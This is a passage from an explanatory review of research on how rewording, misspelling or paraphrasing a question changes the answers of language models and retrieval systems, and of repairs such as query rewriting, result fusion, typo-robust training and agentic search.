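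Hua and colleagues present this as a sign of stability, since 73% of the questions received the same grade every time. But the other 27% changed grade when only the instructions varied, so the effect has not disappeared. On SimpleQA, 12% of the questions changed grade for GPT-4.1-mini. When Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves, at least 18% received more than one grade from the same model. However, the 12% represents only six of 50 questions, and Faghih and colleagues graded wrong answers and missing answers separately, which gave more opportunities for a change. Rewording the instructions may therefore change a model's grades almost as much as rewording the question.

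Faulty paraphrases are a more serious problem for Faghih and colleagues. They repeated their GSM8K analysis with a stricter check that also required GPT-5 to label the two wordings as having the same meaning.

| Model | Grades changed, original check | Grades changed, stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12.7% | 12.8% |

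Under the stricter check, between a third and a half of the changes disappeared for the two strongest models in this table. Part of that may be chance, since each point represents only about ten questions. The stricter check made little difference for the weaker models. Faulty paraphrases plausibly cause many of the strong models' apparent failures, because those models make few other mistakes, but not most of the weak models' failures. The problem should also be smaller for factual questions, where human annotators agreed with the original check more often (97% to 98%, versus 92% on GSM8K).

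Random sampling can't explain the results of Faghih and colleagues, Lunardi and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues, because they all had the models choose the most probable text each time. Commercial models' answers can still vary slightly with that setting, and Faghih and colleagues don't report checking for this by asking the same wording twice. However, they also found large mismatch rates when they ran the same test on the downloadable models, which researchers can control more fully.

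Most of these objections do little to weaken the finding that rephrasing changes GPT-4.1's factual answers. On SimpleQA, the model lost about one in nine of its originally correct answers when each question was judged by the most common grade across its paraphrases. One or two faulty paraphrases would seldom change that grade, and the result did not depend on option wording or answer format. The objections apply most strongly to small losses of average accuracy on multiple-choice tests and to failure rates of a few per cent on the worst of several paraphrases.

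### Comparing the effect of wording with the difficulty of the question

A model's answers vary in correctness for two reasons: some questions are harder than others, and some wordings of the same question are harder than others. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, separate the two. Let θ be the share of a problem's wordings that a model answers correctly, and let A be its overall accuracy. The total variance in correctness is then

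A × (1 − A) = average of θ × (1 − θ) + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the part due to wording, and the second is the part due to differences between problems. Suppose two models each answer 80% of the questions correctly, on five problems with five wordings each. One gets four problems right in every wording and the fifth wrong in every wording, so θ is always 1 or 0 and none of the variance comes from wording. The other gets each problem right in four of its five wordings, so θ is always 0.8 and all of the variance comes from wording.

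Srikanth and colleagues collected 7,782 human paraphrases of 1,000 short reasoning problems and checked each by hand. In one type of problem, the model must judge whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. For example, a bowling ball going into the gutter makes it less likely that the player is getting a strike. For RoBERTa, the older model that did best overall, the published scores imply that wording accounted for 37% to 45% of the variance, depending on the source of the problems.

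That share may be too high, because the rules allowed paraphrases to add small details. Annotators could replace "The man got a discount" with "The man saved 10% with a coupon". The two sentences have the same bearing on whether the man is smiling, but different meanings. The problems also test reasoning rather than memory.

The same formula gives a rough upper limit on the effect of wording for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Faghih and colleagues report that two randomly chosen wordings of the same question received different grades with probability 0.14. Two wordings differ in correctness with probability 2 × θ × (1 − θ), so the average of θ × (1 − θ) is at most 0.07. The true value is lower because some of the differences were between a wrong answer and no answer. Average accuracy was 37.4%, which gives a total variance of 0.234, so wording accounts for at most about 30% of the variance. Whether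 GPT-4.1 answers a SimpleQA question correctly therefore depends much more on which fact the question asks for than on its wording.

None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026. The newest model they tested is GPT-5, whose low failure rates suggest that recall has become less sensitive to wording. Romanou and colleagues measured very small losses from rewording for Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests the same. But GPT-4.1's average accuracy on SimpleQA also hardly changed with rewording, even though almost one in seven of its individual grades changed, so a stable average doesn't show that newer models answer each question consistently.

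## What attempts at repair show about the cause

A repair can test what caused a failure. If engineers change one component, leave the rest alone, and the system then answers a question it had failed on, the failure depended at least partly on that component. Suppose a system fails to answer "How high is Mount Kenya?" and the only useful passage says "elevation". If a program rewrites the question to use "elevation" before the search, and the system then answers it, the wording sent to the search was part of the cause.

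This inference is limited because a repair can compensate for a fault elsewhere. Nothing was wrong with the question about Mount Kenya, and a retriever that links "high" with "elevation" would also have restored the answer. For the same reason, Faustini and colleagues' repairs to voice questions did not show which part of the assistant had failed.

A failed repair is even weaker evidence about the cause, because the rewording may have changed the wrong part of the question. FRANK, a system built at the University of Edinburgh, looks up facts in knowledge bases and accepts only certain forms of question. In *Investigating the use of Paraphrase Generation for Question Reformulation*, Ferguson, Guillou and colleagues (2022) took 20 paraphrases that FRANK could not interpret and reworded them by translating them into French and back. All 20 results kept the meaning, but only one let FRANK recover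 the original question. For example, "How many people will be living in France?" became "how many people will live in France?", which did not fix the wording problem because FRANK needed a term like "population".

### Learning to reword questions for a fixed reader

Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017), in *Ask the Right Questions*, trained a program to reword questions for BiDAF, one of the older reading models in the tests above. The questions were clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, stripped of function words, such as "gandhi deeply influenced count wrote war peace". BiDAF looked for the answer in the top ten Google snippets for each clue. Neither BiDAF nor the snippets changed during the experiment, which had four steps:

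1. The researchers trained a translation model on United Nations documents in six languages, so that it could also "translate" English into English.
2. They improved its paraphrases with about 1.5 million pairs of similar questions.
3. The model reworded quiz clues and BiDAF answered them. The F1 score of each answer served as a reward, and training made rewordings with above-average rewards more likely.
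4. A second network learned to choose the best answer from those BiDAF gave to 20 rewordings of the same clue.

| What BiDAF received | F1 on test clues |
|---|---|
| The original clue | 34.6 |
| One rewording, before step 3 | 31.0 |
| One rewording, after step 3 | 36.8 |
| 20 selections of keywords from the clue, best answer chosen | 42.8 |
| 20 rewordings from before step 3, best answer chosen | 42.9 |
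| 20 rewordings from after step 3, best answer chosen | 45.6 |

The full system gained 11.0 points according to the paper's table, though the text gives 11.4. Most of the gain came from asking 20 times and choosing well among the answers. The rewriter from before step 3 gained 8.3 points this way, although a single one of its rewordings did worse than the original clue. Learning what suited BiDAF added only 2.7 points.

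The system learned odd wordings. Of its top rewordings, 99.8% began with "What is name", and the clue about Gandhi became "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" It repeated informative words and produced some that don't exist, such as "densey" for "dense". The repetition probably helped by giving important words more weight. *Query Expansion and Entity Weighting for Query Reformulation Retrieval* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a study at Amazon, also reports that weighting the names in spoken requests helped far more than adding related names.

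The snippets stayed the same, so better retrieval can't explain the gain. BiDAF must have been failing on text it already had. But a right answer to a rewording doesn't prove that BiDAF understood the rewording. For "utah jazz retired 12 jersey" BiDAF answered Karl Malone, while one garbled rewording produced the correct answer, John Stockton. That rewording had dropped the number 12, and without it the question fits Malone equally well.

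The price of the full system was 20 runs of the reader for every question.

### Rewriting the question for a search engine

In *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023) rewrote the question before the search, a design they called Rewrite-Retrieve-Read. A language model turns the question into one or more search queries, or none if it predicts that a search is unnecessary. Bing runs the queries, and ChatGPT receives the resulting text with the original question, so the rewriting can affect the answer only through the text that the search returns.

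In one version, ChatGPT also wrote the queries. In another, a much smaller model learned the task, first by imitating rewrites that had led to correct answers. It then practised with a reward that depended on both the final answer and whether the retrieved text contained it. These are the results for 1,000 questions based on Google searches:

| Query sent to Bing | Retrieved text contains the answer | Exact match |
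|---|---|---|
| Original question | 76.4% | 45.8% |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 77.5% | 46.4% |
| Rewritten by the trained model | 82.2% | 47.8% |

With the trained rewriter, the search found text containing the answer for another 5.8% of the questions, but exact matches rose by only 2.0 points. Even when the original search had found such text, ChatGPT gave an exact match only 58.4% of the time. Some of its other answers may have been correct in a different form, but better queries can't fix the ones that were wrong.

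Rewriting sometimes made results worse, lowering ChatGPT's accuracy on social science exam questions from 78.2% to 76.4%. It can also lose part of a question's meaning. ChatGPT turned "What 2000 movie does the song 'All Star' appear in?" into "movie 'All Star' 2000", which reads like a search for a film called *All Star*, and the search missed the answer. HyDE, the rewriting method that Cao and colleagues tried, also lowered recall for questions in their original wording.

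Ma and colleagues found that the original question was often not the best query. They tested each question in only one wording, so their results don't show whether rewriting makes a system treat two wordings more alike.

### Searching with several wordings at once

Some systems search with the original question as well as the rewrites, so that one bad rewrite can't lose everything. They then have to merge the ranked lists, often by *reciprocal rank fusion*, which gives each document d the score

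score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d)

where the sum runs over the lists that contain d. *IteraSim RAG* (2026) describes an assistant for fluid-dynamics software that merges the results of the user's question and three rewrites in this way. It uses ranks because the raw similarity scores of different wordings may not be comparable.

Suppose the passage with Mount Kenya's height ranks 8th for "How high is Mount Kenya?" and 1st for "What is the elevation of Mount Kenya?" Its merged score is 1/68 + 1/61, or 0.031. It ranks above a passage about high winds that is 1st for the first question and 30th for the second, which scores 0.028. But a passage that is 1st in one list and missing from the other scores only 0.016, less than the 0.025 for a passage that is 20th in both. Merging can therefore rank the right passage too low when only one wording finds it.

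In *Data Fusion of Synthetic Query Variants With Generative Large Language Models*, Breuer (2024) had GPT-4o write queries for 400 topics and merged the BM25 results of ten queries per topic. Averaged over four news collections, nDCG@10 was 0.370 for the topic's title alone, 0.418 for ten queries written from the title, and 0.499 when GPT-4o was also given a description of what the searcher wanted. More than half of the total gain came from this extra information, which someone typing a few words doesn't supply. Results for some topics got worse, and a hundred queries were hardly better than ten, perhaps because the later ones strayed from the topic.

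A test at Dell found no clear benefit from adding a rewrite of each question. Medrano, Verma and Chhabra (2026), in *Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion*, merged the search results for each of 115 support questions with the results for one rewrite of it. The right article appeared in the top ten for 51.3% of the questions before merging and 47.8% after, a loss of four questions. With two other rewriting instructions, the losses were five and seven questions. The top three results improved slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

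Breuer's baseline search matched only words, so additional wordings of a question could find relevant text that the original wording missed. Dell's baseline already combined word matching with embeddings and a re-ranker, which left less to repair. Dell's test questions also came from the articles themselves, so they may have shared the articles' vocabulary.

Medrano and colleagues also found that writing the extra query took 0.89 seconds on average and that searching took 21% longer. When the re-ranker compared the merged results with the rewrite instead of the user's question, the share of questions with the right article in first place fell from 29.6% to 7.8% in the worst case, because the re-ranker placed articles higher if they matched what the rewrite had added or changed.

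### Training the retriever on typing errors

A retriever can also learn to give a misspelled query the same results as the correct one. Tasawong, Ponwitayarat and colleagues (2023), in *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval*, generated 40 misspelled versions of each training query. Their method scores a set of passages against the correct query and each misspelled version, then converts each query's scores into shares that add up to one. The correct query might give three passages shares of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, while a misspelled version gives them 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. Training penalises the difference and adjusts the encoder to bring the misspelled version's shares closer to the correct query's. The correct query's shares are a fixed target, so this penalty does not pull them towards the misspelled version's.

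This aligns the vectors indirectly, through their scores. The method also compares each passage with many queries, which helps distinguish a misspelled query from similar queries about something else.

The next table shows how much of the loss from typing errors this training recovered. The scores are MRR@10 for artificial errors in MS MARCO queries and nDCG@10 for 60 real mistyped queries. CharacterBERT is a version of BERT that reads the letters of each word instead of subword pieces.

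| Encoder and errors | Correct spelling, ordinary training | Misspelled, ordinary training | Misspelled, new training | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, artificial | 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.260 | 62% |
| BERT, real | 0.682 | 0.276 | 0.432 | 38% |
| CharacterBERT, artificial | 0.321 | 0.162 | 0.288 | 79% |
| CharacterBERT, real | 0.643 | 0.268 | 0.529 | 70% |

The queries and passages were the same before and after the repair, so the misspelled queries must still have contained enough information to find many of the passages. With ordinary training, CharacterBERT handled typing errors hardly better than BERT, and its advantage appeared mainly after training on misspelled queries. The splitting of misspelled words into subword pieces therefore can't be the whole cause.

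This repair adds no delay when someone asks a question. Training BERT took 31 hours with 40 misspellings per query and 18 hours with one, which was already enough to score 0.251 on the artificial errors. On the real queries, BERT's score for the correctly spelled versions fell from 0.682 to 0.673. *Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers Against Typos via Multi-Positive Contrastive Learning* (Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas, 2024) describes a refinement that recovered about as much without such a loss, though with 60 queries either difference may be due to chance. The best general-purpose models that Li and colleagues tested lose far less to typing errors than these BERT retrievers did, so such training now has less to recover.

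### Training the answering model

Retraining reading models on reworded questions recovered a few points in Gan and Ng's tests. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) tried something similar with language models that answer multiple-choice questions from memory. Two commercial models each reworded the questions, giving three wordings of each, including the original. Llama 3.1 8B then answered every wording eight times, with the options in a different order each time. Choi counted a wording as passed only if all eight answers were correct, and kept the questions for which Llama passed one or two of the three wordings, which were about a third of the total.

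To measure consistency, Choi calculates a model's accuracy on each of the three wordings of a question, takes the standard deviation of the three figures, and averages it over all n questions:

XParaCon = −log₂( (1/n) × Σ standard deviation )

A higher score means more consistent answers, and the average deviation halves with each additional point. Choi then fine-tuned three small models to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option remained correct. The table converts the published scores back into average deviations, in percentage points, so lower is better.

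| Small model | Questions | Deviation before → after | Larger model of the same family | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | general knowledge | 22.0 → 16.2 | 10.7 (70B) | 78.1% → 79.8% |
| Mistral 7B | general knowledge | 15.8 → 13.8 | 11.5 (24B) | 69.7% → 73.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | general knowledge | 13.9 → 13.2 | 11.4 (30B) | 80.2% → 82.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | mathematics | 26.4 → 20.1 | 11.6 (70B) | 73.8% → 68.5% |
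| Mistral 7B | mathematics | 15.1 → 16.3 | 9.2 (24B) | 34.4% → 40.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | mathematics | 4.5 → 3.5 | 6.1 (30B) | 94.2% → 95.1% |

Choi concludes that fine-tuning made small models about as consistent as far larger ones. The table supports this only for Qwen3 on mathematics, where the small model was more consistent than the larger one even before fine-tuning. In the other cases, the larger models remained clearly more consistent. On mathematics, fine-tuning made Mistral less consistent and lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.3 points.

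The improvements may not all come from the training. The fine-tuned models also received a new prompt that told them to paraphrase the question first, and Choi did not test the original models with that prompt. Llama's large gains may also reflect the choice of test questions, which were all ones Llama had answered inconsistently. Almost any change to the model would have made it look more consistent on them.

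A multiple-choice test also can't show whether a repair leads a model to give wrong answers where it would otherwise have said it didn't know, because the model always has to pick an option. When Faghih and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase open questions before answering, it mostly replaced "I don't know" with wrong answers.

### Systems that write their own search queries

Search agents routinely rewrite the user's query, which removes some features of the user's wording. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) recorded the queries of agents based on small Qwen 2.5 models. About 5% of the agents' queries contained spelling errors, compared with 16% of the human queries they started from. Question words such as "what" and "how" were 25% to 50% less frequent in the agents' queries.

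The user's wording still affects what the agent searches for. According to *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), the terms in an agent's first query come mainly from the user's latest prompt and the earlier conversation, and few come from the model's own knowledge. If the user writes "how high", the agent may well search for "high" until it sees "elevation" in the results.

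*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects the answers. It tested two methods that let a model decide while answering whether to search. With Search-o1, the model writes its own queries as it reasons. DRAGIN triggers a search when the model's word probabilities suggest uncertainty, and derives the query from the model's internal signals. The table shows accuracy on questions that require combining several facts, using the language model QwQ-32B and the Contriever retriever.

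| Method | Original | Reworded by people | Spelling errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGIN | 26.6% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Search-o1 | 59.2% | 43.4% | 45.8% |

Search-o1 was more than twice as accurate as the other method, but both lost between a fifth and just over a quarter of their correct answers. With BM25 as the search component, Search-o1's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 50.6% when the questions contained spelling errors. The errors were severe. One question began "Who is ght childer ar the directer of filme". People reworded only 100 questions from each collection, so those figures are less certain.

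Some of the sensitivity arises before the system searches. Jang and colleagues compared each original question with two human rewordings, and in up to 55% of cases at least one rewording changed a model's decision about whether to search. Spelling errors also made the models more likely to skip a search they needed, and skipping it can lead a model to give a confident wrong answer from memory.

When a system writes its own queries, much of its sensitivity to phrasing therefore shifts to deciding whether to search and what to search for. The models in this test, QwQ-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, are much less capable than the leading agents of late 2026, which may restate a badly worded question more reliably. Comparing the queries that such an agent writes for two equivalent wordings of a question would show how much of the difference in wording carries over into the queries.

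Repeated searching creates its own problems. In the logs of Pezzuti and colleagues, one agent searched 186 times for a single question, while people typically give up after rewording a question two or three times. More searches are not necessarily more varied. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) reports that, among five agents, those that repeated nearly the same query more often were less accurate (a correlation of −0.83). An agent that varies its queries can move away from what the user asked, a risk the survey *SoK* (2026) calls semantic drift.

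A system with a more elaborate search can also answer more questions without becoming less faithful to its sources. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) tests one such system, Smart Search, on paraphrased questions about geographical data. Smart Search left 31% of them unanswered, compared with 55% for plain RAG, and its answers scored 74 out of 100 for agreement with the retrieved documents, compared with 71 for plain RAG. But an answer can agree with a document that doesn't address the question, and Smart Search scored only 66 for overall correctness.
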